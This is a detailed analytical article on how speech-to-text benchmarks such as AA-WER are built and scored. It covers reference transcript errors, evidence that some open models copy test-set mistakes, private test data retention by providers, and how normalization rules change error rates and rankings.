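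The choice of transcript can also change which model comes first. Toyin and colleagues scored 11 open models on 3,430 clips of people who stutter, once against each kind of transcript. A model that NVIDIA built to follow the sound closely came first on the verbatim text with 17.2%, but fifth on the tidied text with 27.4%. NVIDIA's Canary, which also uses the words it has already written to predict the next one, came first on the tidied text with 13.9% and second on the verbatim text with 22.0%. Stuttered speech is an extreme case, but both kinds of transcript are useful for it. Someone who stutters wants the tidied text when dictating an article, while a speech therapist needs to see the repetitions.

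*Beyond Word Error Rate* has figures for commercial services that are closer to the AA-WER leaders. Its researchers recorded one person reading prepared messages, then scored each transcript against the script and against what the reader had really said, including repeats and self-corrections. For the 73 messages recorded in a quiet room, the error rates were:

| Service and setting | Against the script | Against the spoken words |
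|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Transcribe, default | 6.9% | 3.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Transcribe, tidied | 3.9% | 4.6% |
| Scribe v2 Realtime, default | 12.8% | 8.8% |
| Scribe v2 Realtime, tidied | 5.1% | 4.5% |

Google's tidied setting is better against the script and slightly worse against the spoken words, though the second difference is small enough to be chance. With the live version of Scribe v2, the tidied setting has the lower error rate against both, so tidying can help even under verbatim scoring. The default output contained extra words the reader never said, equal to 5.7% of the words in the reference, and the tidied setting removed most of them.

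Tidied text is sometimes more useful for a voice agent. When the caller in AA-AgentTalk says "A A C, excuse me, A C C", a company needs only "A C C". A model that wrote just that would be marked as missing up to five words, depending on how the normalizer counts the letters.

Artificial Analysis reduces the problem by telling models that accept written instructions to transcribe verbatim, but it can't do this for other models. Much of the remaining penalty probably falls on Earnings22, where people speak most freely. That dataset has a 25% weight, so a model that loses two points there by tidying loses half a point overall, nearly as much as Scribe v2's lead over Gemini 3 Pro.

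### Who checks the corrections

Artificial Analysis calls the corrected transcripts its "best effort", based on manual review and "cross-validation across the dataset". It doesn't explain how the cross-validation worked. It has published the transcripts for both public datasets and asked people to report mistakes. In late November 2026 the transcripts were still at version 1.0. Perhaps people have reported too few errors to justify a new release, or Artificial Analysis has not yet acted on the reports.

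The best outside check comes from Lebryk and colleagues, who used four models to flag errors in the VoxPopuli transcripts. Artificial Analysis had corrected 93% of the errors they flagged. The human corrections that the models missed were mostly changes of format. This is good evidence that the reviewers caught most of the clear mistakes.

The other 7% may be errors that the reviewers missed or places where all four models were wrong. If Artificial Analysis's 628 clips are typical of the test set, this 7% is about 25 words out of some 18,000. The gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Scribe v2 on VoxPopuli is 0.1 points, or about 18 words. A wrong reference word adds the same error to both models' scores if both transcribed the speaker correctly, so few of these 25 words are likely to affect the gap. Even so, the top two scores on VoxPopuli are too close to rank the models reliably.

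Models are useful for checking transcripts because they are cheap and don't get tired, but a reference corrected with their help may favor them. *Beyond Word Error Rate* includes a test for this bias. A program proposed changes to the script wherever several of the 11 services transcribed the same departure from it, and one listener accepted or rejected each proposal. The researchers then rebuilt the reference 11 times, each time leaving out the changes that depended on one service's output. No service's error rate against its own rebuilt reference rose by more than 0.3 points, or by more than 1.2 points under a stricter rule for accepting changes, but the order of the three best settings changed. Artificial Analysis could run a similar test if it used model outputs to find mistakes.

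Human reviewers can also make mistakes, especially with names. One correction that Durmus and colleagues print changes "Artur" to "Arthur" in a call where another speaker has a Portuguese name, Rui Paulo. "Artur" is the usual Portuguese spelling, so the original may well have been right. Nobody can settle this from the audio alone. AA-AgentTalk has an advantage here because the written prompt shows the intended spelling, but its transcripts are private, so outsiders can't check them.

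## Guarding against models fitted to the test

Artificial Analysis keeps AA-AgentTalk private because a public test becomes less informative once developers can train on it. Anyone can download the VoxPopuli and Earnings22 recordings with their transcripts and train a model on both. Another developer might leave them out of the training data but train many versions of a model and release whichever scores best on VoxPopuli, which favors versions that happen to suit those particular recordings. Either way, the score can improve without the model getting better at transcribing a customer's phone call. Researchers call such gains benchmark optimization, or "benchmaxxing".

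### Leaked recordings and learned habits

*Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) describes three ways test data can end up in training data by accident. A developer may scrape a website that hosts the test set. The test set may consist of material that was already public, such as Wikipedia articles. Or a tester may send the test to a company's service, and the company may store it and later train on it. VoxPopuli and Earnings22 are exposed to the first two risks, since both are online and come from public speeches and calls. The main risk for AA-AgentTalk is that a company will store the test audio sent to its service and train on it.

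A model can also learn how a dataset's transcribers write without training on any test clips. VoxPopuli has an official training portion, which developers are free to use, and its transcripts come from the same source as the test transcripts. A model trained on them may learn to leave out the opening "Thank you", as the transcribers do.

Keeping recordings private protects a test against leaks. It does less against habits a model has learned from public recordings, because those habits will also raise its score on private recordings from the same source.

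### Three probes for copying

In August, Lebryk and colleagues at Hume AI published a study of how common this is. They tested 11 open models, which anyone can download and run. Each of their three probes uses passages where a model has no good reason, based on the recording, to match the reference transcript exactly. Hume had released early results in July, when *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026) introduced the company's own set of tests for voice AI.

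**Wrong references.** Where VoxPopuli's reference transcript is wrong, a model that follows the audio should disagree with it. The researchers counted how often each of the 11 models wrote the wrong version where their panel of four models had flagged an error (about 3% of the words). The panel models were among the 11 and could never copy an error they had helped to flag, so the researchers tested each one on the errors that the other three had flagged. They repeated the count with the corrections that people at Artificial Analysis had made. The last column of the table gives results for newer recordings, discussed below.

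| Model | Developer | Human-marked errors copied | Panel-flagged errors copied | Panel-flagged errors copied, 2026 recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | Cohere | 52% | 30% | 12% |
| Granite Speech 4.1 2B | IBM | 42% | 21% | 12% |
| Canary-Qwen 2.5B | NVIDIA | 41% | 23% | 15% |
| Higgs Audio v3 8B | Boson AI | 39% | 21% | 17% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | Microsoft | 38% | 19% | 19% |
| Parakeet TDT 0.6B v2 | NVIDIA | 38% | 18% | 12% |
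| Qwen3-ASR 0.6B | Alibaba | 19% | 9% | 9% |
| Moonshine Streaming | Moonshine AI | 14% | 6% | 10% |
| Voxtral Mini 3B | Mistral | 9% | 4% | 13% |
| Whisper Large v3 | OpenAI | 8% | 2% | 7% |
| Kimi-Audio 7B | Moonshot AI | 7% | 3% | 14% |

For most models the rate is roughly twice as high on the human-marked errors, but the ranking hardly changes. The rate is probably higher because the panel flags an error only if all four of its models transcribed the right words, which leaves out passages that are hard to hear. The 93% overlap with Artificial Analysis's corrections suggests that few of the flagged errors are false alarms, but it doesn't show how many errors the panel missed, so the true share of wrong words may be higher than 3%.

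The six models that copied the most errors from the reference transcripts also had the lowest word error rates on the uncorrected VoxPopuli test, between 5.4% and 5.8%. The other five had error rates of at least 6.5%, and each copied at most a tenth of the panel-flagged errors. Copying could explain much of this gap of at least 0.7 percentage points. If 3% of the reference words are wrong, copying lowered the error rates of the six heavy copiers by about half a point more, on average, than those of the other five. The reduction was about 0.9 points for Cohere Transcribe, which copied 30% of the errors, and less than 0.1 points for Whisper Large v3.

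The same arithmetic shows that a model can score below about 3% on the original transcripts only by reproducing some of their errors. If 30 of 1,000 reference words are wrong, a perfect transcript of the speech disagrees with the reference in those 30 places and scores 3.0%. A model that scores 2.5% has only 25 words counted as errors, so it must have matched at least five of the wrong words. If it misheard 15 other words, it must have matched 20 of the 30.

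This 3% threshold catches only extreme cases. Cohere Transcribe, for example, copies a lot and still scores well above it. The threshold also doesn't apply to the corrected transcripts in AA-WER, so Gemini 3 Pro's 1.7% on VoxPopuli is no reason for suspicion.

A model that reproduces an error in the reference transcript may just be following its own style, such as dropping courtesies everywhere. Style is a less likely explanation when a model writes a number that has been removed from the audio. In *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition*, Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird replaced numbers in the recordings with silence, along with any repetition of the same number in the clip, and checked whether the models wrote them anyway. One model still wrote "2011" when the year was silenced in a speech about the 2011 draft budget.

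On LibriSpeech, a public collection of audiobook readings, some of the strongest models restored 30% to 40% of the silenced numbers. On VoxPopuli, Cohere Transcribe restored 27%.

Some numbers are easy to guess from the rest of the sentence, so the researchers looked separately at the 62 of 92 VoxPopuli numbers that were hardest for the models to predict without sound. Cohere Transcribe's restoration rate rose to 36% on these, and Canary-Qwen's rose from 14% to 24%, whereas both rates should have fallen if the models had been guessing from context. Moonshine restored none of the 62.

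The samples are small, and the finding doesn't hold for all the models that copied heavily. The researchers also had a synthetic copy of a 2026 parliamentary speaker's voice read the same sentences. Only Cohere Transcribe and Canary-Qwen restored significantly more numbers from the original recordings than from this new voice.

VoxPopuli always spells the title "Mr", while LibriSpeech spells it "Mister". Lebryk and colleagues measured how often each model matched each dataset's spelling and took the lower of the two rates, so a model that always uses one form scores 0% and one that chooses at random scores 50% at most. Six of the 11 models scored significantly above 50%, and some reached about 90%. Eight exceeded 50% on a subtler choice between "any one" and "anyone", both of which occur in LibriSpeech.

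This is weak evidence of an inflated score. Artificial Analysis's normalizer turns "Dr." into "doctor", and if it treats "Mr" the same way, matching the dataset's spelling doesn't improve a model's score. A model can also identify the dataset from the wording, since novels are worded differently from speeches in Parliament. But the result does show that many models adjust their output to the dataset, and such a model can copy VoxPopuli's mistakes without making them elsewhere.

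### What sets off the copying

The heavy copiers can often transcribe the same words correctly in another setting. Cohere Transcribe never wrote the opening "Thank you" when given the full clip, but it wrote it 94% of the time when Lebryk and colleagues cut the audio down to the opening. Parakeet went from 0% to 100%.

The voice also affects whether models omit words. In one clip that Lebryk and colleagues describe, six of the 11 models omitted the "Thank you". Five still omitted it when a synthetic copy of the speaker's voice read the sentence. Only Phi-4 omitted it when the voice was copied from a parliamentary speaker recorded in 2026, and none did with a generic synthetic voice.

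Even unrelated sound at the end of a clip can greatly reduce the copying. When the researchers added eight seconds of ordinary conversation to the VoxPopuli clips, the share of panel-flagged errors that Cohere Transcribe copied fell from 30% to 6%, and Canary-Qwen's fell from 23% to 5%. Adding eight seconds of another VoxPopuli speech made no difference. Granite, another heavy copier, stayed at about 20% in both cases.

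The researchers also reduced copying by changing the models' internal calculations. They compared how the models processed the same speech with VoxPopuli audio added and with audiobook audio added, then removed the difference while the models transcribed VoxPopuli. This corrected about nine in ten copied errors in Cohere Transcribe, Canary-Qwen and Parakeet. The models became more accurate, with error rates against the panel's corrected text falling by 25% to 40%, but their scores against the benchmark's original transcripts got worse.

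### The recordings from 2026

Lebryk and colleagues also collected European Parliament recordings from June 2026, after every model's training had ended. They followed VoxPopuli's procedure, and the new transcripts have the same kinds of mistakes. Five of the six heavy copiers reproduced fewer of the mistakes than they had on VoxPopuli (last column of the table). Cohere Transcribe's rate fell from 30% to 12%, while Phi-4's stayed at 19%.

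Four of the other five models copied more than before, and Kimi-Audio's rate rose from 3% to 14%. The models can't have memorized the new transcripts, so some of these matches probably come from ordinary mishearing, tidying or mistakes by the panel. If the new errors are easier to reproduce by accident, Cohere Transcribe's fall is more striking.

The new recordings also help to distinguish leaked test data from a general habit of writing like the Parliament's transcribers. Those transcribers still left out the same words in 2026, so a general habit should have carried over to the new recordings. For most of the models that copied heavily, the copying carried over only in part, so they seem to have learned something specific to the VoxPopuli recordings.

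Familiarity with the speakers does not explain the copying. In the version of VoxPopuli on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data, 40% of the test speakers also appear in the training portion. But the heavy copiers reproduced a smaller share of the errors for these speakers (22%) than for the others (26%).

The results with silenced numbers suggest that Cohere Transcribe and Canary-Qwen may have memorized some test clips, because a transcription habit can't tell a model which year was silenced. In July, Ayllon and colleagues interpreted such results as memorization, but in August, Lebryk and colleagues left open whether the cause was leaked data, memorization or choosing model versions by their benchmark scores. They also noted that most of the models that copied heavily were trained on less than a million hours of audio, while Qwen3, which copied much less, was trained on 40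 million.

### The models at the top of AA-WER

All 11 models in the study are open, so it has no results for Scribe v2 or Gemini 3 Pro. Voxtral Mini, a smaller relative of the third-placed Voxtral Small, is the closest model in the study to the top three. Voxtral Mini copied only 9% of the human-marked errors.

Anyone could run Hume's probes for wrong references and silenced numbers on commercial services, because Hume has published its code and these two probes need only a model's output. Independent results would be welcome, since Hume has its own benchmark with private recordings and so has some interest in showing that public ones fall short. Hugging Face has added a "Benchmark fitting" page with results for wrong references and spelling for the models on its Open ASR Leaderboard.

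The corrected transcripts in AA-WER give some protection, since a model that reproduces VoxPopuli's original mistakes now scores worse. But the corrected transcripts are also public, so developers can train on them, and a model that has memorized them still has an advantage over one that relies on the audio.

The scores on the individual datasets are better evidence of whether Scribe v2 was fitted to the public tests. Its largest lead was on the private AA-AgentTalk, where its error rate was 1.6%, compared with 2.3% for the runner-up, AssemblyAI's Universal-3 Pro. On the public datasets, it came second to Gemini 3 Pro on VoxPopuli and led the next model on Earnings22 by 0.3 points. If its developers had fitted it to the public tests, it should have had its largest lead on one of those.

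Gemini 3 Pro was not in the top three on AA-AgentTalk, but its other published scores imply an error rate there of about 2.5%, which is 0.9 points higher than Scribe v2's. Since AA-AgentTalk counts for half of the total, this gap accounts for about 0.45 points of Scribe v2's overall 0.6-point lead. Training on the public recordings is therefore unlikely to explain Scribe v2's first place, but outsiders can't check the recordings that produced most of its lead.

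### Hugging Face's private recordings

In May, Hugging Face added private recordings from Appen and DataoceanAI to the Open ASR Leaderboard. The 11 sets include American, British, Australian, Canadian and Indian accents. A developer first reports results on the public sets, and Hugging Face checks those results before running the private test itself.

Hugging Face publishes average scores for groups of recordings, such as American accents and other accents, but no score for any single set. This makes it harder for developers to tune a model to one supplier or accent. The default ranking uses only the public recordings, but visitors can add the private ones and see how many places each model moves.

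Wei Chu, a researcher at Olewave, objected in a comment below the announcement that both suppliers also sell data to companies that train speech-to-text models. Hugging Face had already conceded that a supplier's customers could have an advantage. It has asked both suppliers not to give the test recordings to clients, but similar recordings might also help those clients. Because the two suppliers count equally in the private average, an advantage with one affects only half of it. In reply to Chu, the article's author said the default average leaves out the private results because of this concern.

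Hume found that some models reproduce VoxPopuli's transcription mistakes when a recording sounds like VoxPopuli, which supports the objection. A model trained on a supplier's other recordings could learn that supplier's conventions in much the same way, even if the test clips were kept secret. Publishing separate results for each supplier would make such an advantage easier to spot, but would also give developers the detail Hugging Face wants to withhold.

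Artificial Analysis recruited its own readers for AA-AgentTalk, so the objection doesn't apply there in the same form. But it has published the prompt categories and a few samples, which a developer could use to make similar recordings. Training on those recordings might also make a model better at transcribing real requests to voice agents, in which case the higher score would be justified.

Artificial Analysis relies more on private data than Hugging Face does. In September, it also doubled the private share of its language model index to 40%, and said one reason was to prevent gaming (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

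### Sending private audio to the companies under test

A tester can run an open model on its own computers without sending the recordings to the developer. Scribe v2 runs on ElevenLabs' servers, so this is not possible. Artificial Analysis tests the providers' services directly, so it has to send them the AA-AgentTalk audio, though not the reference transcripts.

Several providers may keep or reuse what customers send:

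- ElevenLabs uses certain customer data to improve its models unless the customer opts out. It excludes enterprise customers by default. According to ElevenLabs' *Zero Retention Mode (Enterprise)*, it normally stores both the audio and the transcript, but selected enterprise customers can have most of this data deleted as soon as a request is complete.
- Deepgram includes audio in its model improvement program unless the customer adds an opt-out to each request.
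- AssemblyAI also lets customers opt out of model training, as AssemblyAI's *Data retention and model training* explains.
- Google Cloud uses data from its Speech-to-Text service for improvements only if the customer has opted in. This policy covers a different service from Gemini 3 Pro.

Artificial Analysis calls AA-AgentTalk "held-out", but it doesn't say whether it opts out of training, has deletion agreements with the providers or uses accounts that exclude its data. The integrity terms in its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* forbid language model providers to identify Artificial Analysis' requests and treat them differently from those of ordinary customers, but don't mention storing test data or training on it.

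Accidental reuse would probably have little effect, because AA-AgentTalk has just over four hours of audio, very little compared with a large model's training data. The provider would also have to produce its own transcripts, and if it used its existing model for this, the new model would learn the old one's mistakes.

Deliberate reuse is a greater risk. A company that recognized the clips could pay people to transcribe them all within days, though nothing suggests that any company has done this. The risk was lowest for the February ranking, when the recordings were new, and it grows as companies that have already received them release new models.

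The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that tests AI reasoning, has a stricter policy. Its *ARC Prize Verified* requires every provider to agree not to retain the test data. The foundation still calls its main test set "semi-private" because some tasks may leak over time. It tracks the gap between public and semi-private scores for signs of leaks, and it releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year.

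Such a policy can leave gaps in a ranking. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's website, reports that the foundation declined to run its verified tests on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 because of a data retention requirement. If Artificial Analysis made the same demand, it might have to leave out some services that buyers want to compare.

A secure computing environment could also keep the test data hidden from providers. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a trial in which Google put a Gemini Flash Lite model into such an environment. The outside testers couldn't see the model's weights, the numbers it had learned in training, and Google couldn't see the test prompts. For AA-WER, every provider would have to take part, and Artificial Analysis would need to confirm that the model in the environment was the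 one customers use.

Artificial Analysis could check for leaks more simply by periodically recording new clips in the same way. If a model does much better on the old clips than on the new ones, while its competitors do about equally well on both, it has probably trained on the old ones. Lebryk and colleagues made a similar comparison with the parliamentary recordings from 2026. Replacing all of AA-AgentTalk would take only about 250 minutes of finished audio, but Artificial Analysis would have to record considerably more than that, since it discarded almost two-thirds of its recordings the first time.

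## Removing formatting differences before scoring

A model that transcribes every word correctly can still lose points if its formatting differs from that of a correct reference transcript. The normalizer is meant to prevent this by using a fixed set of rules to rewrite both texts in one standard form.

*Measuring the Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition Solutions* (2024) shows how much these rules can matter. Across its datasets, the average word error rate fell from 21.8% for the raw text to 11.3% after the researchers removed capitals and punctuation. The fuller rules from OpenAI's Whisper, with some additions for German, lowered it by only another 1.1 points, to 10.2%, but even that is more than Scribe v2's lead in AA-WER.

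### The Whisper normalizer

OpenAI listed its rules in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), the paper that introduced Whisper. For English, the program converts everything to lower case and then applies the following kinds of steps. Most of the examples come from OpenAI's tests of the code, reproduced in Qodo's *Testing English Text Normalization Components in OpenAI Whisper*.

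| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Delete anything in brackets or parentheses | "[laughter]" disappears |
| Delete the fillers "hmm", "mm", "mhm", "mmm", "uh" and "um" | "um, yes" becomes "yes" |
| Expand contractions and titles | "let's" becomes "let us", "Mr." becomes "mister" |
| Remove punctuation, accents and most symbols | "café" becomes "cafe" |
| Write numbers and amounts in digits | "two dollars and seventy cents" becomes "$2.70" |
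| Change British spellings to American ones | "mobilisation" becomes "mobilization" |

Numbers cause the most trouble, because the program can join words that belong to separate numbers. It turns "nineteen ninety nine" into "1999", which is usually right. But *The Hidden Cost of Digits* (Kacprzak and Fraś, 2026) gives the example of a speaker who lists "one hundred, two, one, one". The program removes the commas before it converts the numbers, so the reference becomes "10211". If a model outputs "100, 2, 1, 1", the program leaves it as four separate words. This perfect transcript gets four errors against a one-word reference, a rate of 400%. Clock times cause the same problem, because "twelve twenty-five" becomes "1225" while "12:25" becomes "12 25".

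In another of their examples, the program treats "mm" as a filler word, so "0.01 mm" loses its unit. According to OpenAI's checks, "10mm" without a space keeps it.

OpenAI's researchers admitted that their rules were imperfect and might favor Whisper, since they had developed the rules alongside it. To check, they compared their normalizer with an independent one. The two normalizers had similar effects on most datasets. On three, OpenAI's lowered Whisper's error rates significantly more, because those reference transcripts contained many contractions or written-out amounts. Any added rule can favor some models in this way, since it helps only those whose transcripts contain the formatting differences it removes.

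### The additions in version 2.0

Artificial Analysis started from a public package of the Whisper rules and added its own rules for digit grouping, leading zeros, spoken symbols, clock times, spelling and names. For example, suppose a caller leaves a name, a phone number and a time, and a model transcribes them all correctly. The table shows how the rules apply, using Artificial Analysis's examples of a number, a time and a name.

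| Stage | Reference | Output | Errors | WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw text | Um, I'm Mateo. Call 1405 553 272 at 7pm. | I am Matteo, call 1405553272 at 7:00pm. | 8 in 9 words | 89% |
| After the Whisper rules | i am mateo call 1405 553 272 at 7 pm | i am matteo call 1405553272 at 7 0 pm | 5 in 10 words | 50% |
| After the additions in 2.0 | same as the output | same as the reference | 0 | 0% |

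In the raw text, only the word "at" matches. The Whisper rules remove the differences caused by the filler, the contraction, the capitals and the punctuation. Five errors remain: one in the name, three in the phone number (one substitution and two deletions), and one from the "0" left over from "7:00".

Suppose the model got the last digit of the phone number wrong. Under the Whisper rules there would still be five errors, so a model with the right number would score no better than one with the wrong number. Under the 2.0 rules, the wrong digit would be the only error.

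Artificial Analysis calls its grouping rule "digit splitting", which suggests that each digit becomes a separate word. If so, three wrong digits count as three errors, and the sentence above has 17 words instead of 10. Kacprzak and Fraś point out that the way a normalizer writes numbers changes the total word count, and therefore the weight of every other error. A misheard name in a sentence with a long phone number would then raise the error rate less than it would without splitting.

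Version 2.0 keeps leading zeros in numbers. Hugging Face's published copy of the Whisper code converts numbers written in digits to ordinary integers, so "007" becomes "7", but it turns the spoken form "double oh seven" into "007". A correct output can therefore count as wrong, and a model that drops the zeros from a customer code can go unpenalized if the reference has the code in digits.

The symbol rule treats "engagement underscore rate" and "engagement_rate" as equal, and the spelling rule adds pairs such as "totalled" and "totaled" to Whisper's list.

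The rule for names covers "ambiguous proper nouns in our dataset", so Artificial Analysis fitted it to these recordings. Accepting either spelling is fair when nobody could tell "Mateo" from "Matteo" by ear. It would be wrong if a caller spelled the name out, and a company looking up the customer's record may need the exact spelling even if the caller didn't.

### Versions 2.1 and 2.2

Artificial Analysis extended the rules in April 2026 (version 2.1) and again in May (version 2.2). These are the main forms that it began to treat as equal:

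| Difference | Example | Version |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping in phone numbers and IDs | CLM-2024-0873 / CLM 2024 0873 | 2.1 |
| Spelled-out letters | S I N G H / S-I-N-G-H | 2.1 |
| Ranges | 15-20 minutes / fifteen to twenty minutes | 2.1 |
| Compounds | hard-coded / hardcoded | 2.1 |
| Curly and straight apostrophes | we’re / we're | 2.2 |
| Percentages with a sign | -12% / negative twelve percent | 2.2 |
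| Hyphenated phrases | 18-year-old / 18 year old | 2.2 |
| Code, web and email addresses | gmail.com / gmail dot com | 2.2 |
| Decimals, fractions and version numbers | 1.25 inches / one and a quarter inches | 2.2 |
| Units | mg/dL / milligrams per deciliter | 2.2 |

Version 2.1 also fixed two cases where the Whisper rules lose or change what the speaker said. In one, the speaker repeats an amount. Whisper's code keeps a running total, so "twelve million twelve million" becomes 24000000. A model that wrote "24 million" would then be scored as correct, while one that wrote "12 million 12 million" would have two errors. Artificial Analysis now keeps the two amounts separate.

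Whisper's rules also delete text in brackets because transcribers use brackets for notes such as "[music]", but this removes the area code from "(303) 775-4498" too. Since version 2.1, Artificial Analysis has removed only the notes and kept bracketed words that belong to the transcript.

Three of the five leading models from February were still in the ranking in November under the same names, according to Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*:

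| Model | February (2.0) | November (2.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Scribe v2 | 2.3% | 2.2% |
| Voxtral Small | 3.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.1% | 2.9% |

All three scores fell, as one would expect from a more forgiving normalizer, and the recordings, reference transcripts and weights stayed the same. The normalizer is therefore a likely cause, but perhaps not the only one, because the companies may also have changed their services in those nine months without renaming them. How a company runs a model can change its score by far more than 0.2 points. In November, Artificial Analysis listed the same open model, Whisper Large v3, at 4.1%, 4.5% and 10.1% with three different hosting companies.

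If Artificial Analysis kept the transcripts from February, it could settle this by scoring them again with the new rules. Its version history doesn't include this comparison. In any case, the order of the three models is the same, and Scribe v2's lead over Voxtral Small went from 0.7 to 0.6 points, a change small enough to come from rounding.

### Too strict or too loose

A rule that treats two written forms as the same can only remove differences, so a lower error rate doesn't show that the rule is good. Deleting all numbers, for example, would also lower most models' error rates.

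*What is lost in Normalization?* (2024) found that Whisper's normalization rules for languages other than English delete the vowel signs of Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and other languages along with the punctuation. Those signs are part of the words, so the rules accidentally keep vowel errors from counting against a model.

The losses are usually smaller in English. *OpenWER* (Kuhn and Zimmermann, 2026) presents a scoring program that accepts compounds written as one word or two, and concedes that the program ignores the difference between "setup" and "set up". Few readers of a transcript would mind that, or mind that AA-WER treats "hard-coded" and "hardcoded" as the same.

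Codes and amounts need more care because the same spoken words can stand for different numbers. Version 2.2 accepts "99.99" for "ninety-nine ninety-nine", which is right for a price but would hide a mistake if the caller was giving the extension 9999. Artificial Analysis says it accepts such pairs only where the spoken and written forms match, and that it still penalizes a model for losing a meaningful part of "F-150", "W-2", "$50" or "5%". The published examples don't show how the program distinguishes a price from an extension.

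Anyone who writes such rules can test them by adding mistakes to correct transcripts, such as changing one digit in every code, and checking that the error count rises each time. Another option is to score critical values such as account numbers separately, as some other tests do.

### How the rules change rankings

The choice of normalizer can change a ranking because models format text differently, so formatting adds more errors to some scores than to others. *Analyzing and Fine-Tuning Whisper Models for Multilingual Pilot Speech Transcription* (2025) compared two versions of Whisper, Large and Turbo, on speech from aircraft cockpits. On the raw text, Large had the lower error rate, 68.5% against 70.2% for Turbo. After Whisper's English normalizer was applied, Turbo had the lower rate, 48.9% against 52.1% for Large.

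Kacprzak and Fraś found a similar reversal with a single model. They ran Whisper Large v3 twice on English recordings from VoxPopuli, once as usual and once with a prompt that led it to write numbers as words, as in the reference transcripts. Without a rule for numbers, the prompted version scored slightly better, with an error rate of 8.38% against 8.46%. After they converted the numbers in both the output and the references to digits, it scored clearly worse, at 8.36% against 7.87%. The prompt had made the transcripts less accurate, but the matching number format had hidden the extra errors.

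A normalizer can also hide differences that customers care about. *Preference-ASR* (Koluguri, Meister et al., 2026) tested four models on 1,582 clips where the user wanted a particular style of capitals and punctuation. When the models had no instructions about style, Microsoft's Phi-4 Multimodal had the highest error rate under full normalization (3.9%) but the lowest when capitals and punctuation counted (5.9%, against 9.4% or more for the others). AA-WER removes capitals and punctuation, so buyers can't use it to find out which service produces the most readable text.

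In each of these three studies, changing the normalization rules altered the gap by more than 0.3 points, the difference between second and fifth place in the February ranking. Other, equally sensible rules might well reorder those places. Scribe v2's first place is less likely to change, though nobody outside Artificial Analysis has checked it by running another normalizer on the same outputs.

### Several acceptable references

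A tester can list more than one correct answer instead of rewriting both texts. In *Style-agnostic evaluation of ASR using multiple reference transcripts* (2024), McNamara, del Río Fernández and colleagues tried this at Rev, the company behind Rev AI, with a verbatim and a tidied transcript of each recording. Where the two differed, the scoring program accepted either version.

On 16 podcast episodes, OpenAI's service had an error rate of 11.2% against the verbatim transcripts. The researchers then applied the Whisper rules and their own rules for repetitions and phrases such as "you know", which lowered the rate to 9.2%. Accepting either transcript lowered it to 5.5%. The rules had missed differences such as repeated phrases of three or more words and remarks spoken over someone else.

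They did the same with 10 hours of Earnings-22:

| Service | Verbatim reference | Tidied reference | Either accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 13.11% | 6.41% | 4.50% |
| Rev AI, verbatim setting | 7.74% | 14.57% | 6.35% |
| Rev AI, tidied setting | 14.06% | 5.37% | 5.29% |

Each column has a different winner. With only one reference, Rev could have come first either way by choosing the setting that matched it.

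The last column is also an imperfect measure. A second accepted answer can only help a model, so part of the fall is automatic. The program may also combine pieces of the two transcripts into a sentence that neither transcriber wrote. Rev's transcribers produced both references, so McNamara and colleagues expect a small bias toward Rev's models, which makes OpenAI's first place in that column more convincing.

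*asr_eval* (Sedukhin and Kostin, 2026) lets the transcriber mark acceptable alternatives in the transcript, as in "{10|ten} {mm|millimeters}", and put a wildcard where the speech is unclear. Each alternative applies only at that point in the recording. With this method, AA-WER could accept both "Mateo" and "Matteo" in one clip but require the correct spelling in another where the caller spells the name out.

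They estimate that even in clear speech, 1% to 2% of words have more than one acceptable form. That is nearly as high as the error rate of the best models in AA-WER, so testing models this accurate requires either a very good normalizer or reference transcripts that mark the acceptable alternatives.

Normalization may also fail to remove the advantage a model gains from learning a dataset's style. Sedukhin and Kostin fine-tuned a medium-sized Whisper model on Russian voice messages and relabeled 500 test clips with all acceptable forms. After 800 training steps, the error rate had fallen by about three points against the original transcripts, whichever normalizer they used, but it had not fallen against the relabeled ones. The model had learned the transcribers' spelling habits, much as some models have learned those in VoxPopuli.

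### Whether outsiders can use the same rules

Artificial Analysis has published its corrected transcripts and describes its normalizer with examples, but doesn't mention releasing the code in its announcement or methodology. The Whisper rules that the normalizer builds on are public. Someone who reruns the VoxPopuli half of the public recordings with only those rules should expect somewhat higher error rates than the official ones, and couldn't easily tell whether a difference came from the model or from the rules they lacked.

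Hugging Face publishes its evaluation scripts, and *Open ASR Leaderboard* describes one set of Whisper-style rules for all 86 systems it covers. Anyone can read the code, see that it joins "b b c" into "bbc" and "a m" into "am", and object if a rule seems unfair.

Artificial Analysis may have a reason to withhold the part of its code that lists name variants, since the list would reveal some of the names in its private recordings. It could still publish the other rules.

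## Running the models and combining their scores

A model's score also depends on how Artificial Analysis runs the model and averages the results. The February ranking measures batch transcription, in which a service receives a whole recording after it ends. Since May, Artificial Analysis has had a separate test for streaming transcription, which produces text while someone is still speaking.

### Calling the provider's service

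Artificial Analysis sends its recordings to the same interface that customers use, so the score reflects everything that happens between the upload and the finished transcript. This includes any noise reduction, audio splitting or text cleanup that a speech-to-text company applies to its customers' recordings.

This favors companies that have put work into their service, and it can hurt an open model if its host runs it badly. That may be why one hosted copy of Whisper Large v3 scored 10.1% while two others scored below 5%. A host can also do better than the developer. In November, Artificial Analysis listed Deepgram's Nova-3 at 5.2% on Deepgram's own service and 4.8% on the service of Telnyx, a communications company.

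A model's score also depends on its settings. Google lets customers choose how much reasoning some Gemini models do before they answer. In November, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 2.8% on the high setting and 3.6% on the low one, a bigger difference than Scribe v2's lead in February. The February announcement doesn't give a setting for Gemini 3 Pro, so customers can't tell which one produced its 2.9% score.

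### One instruction for every model that accepts one

Models that accept written instructions get the same prompt: "Transcribe the audio verbatim, outputting only spoken words in sequence." Asking for a verbatim transcript discourages tidying, which would count as errors against a verbatim reference, and asking for only spoken words discourages additions. If a model began with "Here is the transcript", those four words would count as insertions. An average AA-AgentTalk clip has about 80 words, so the model's error rate on that clip would be 5% even if the rest were perfect.

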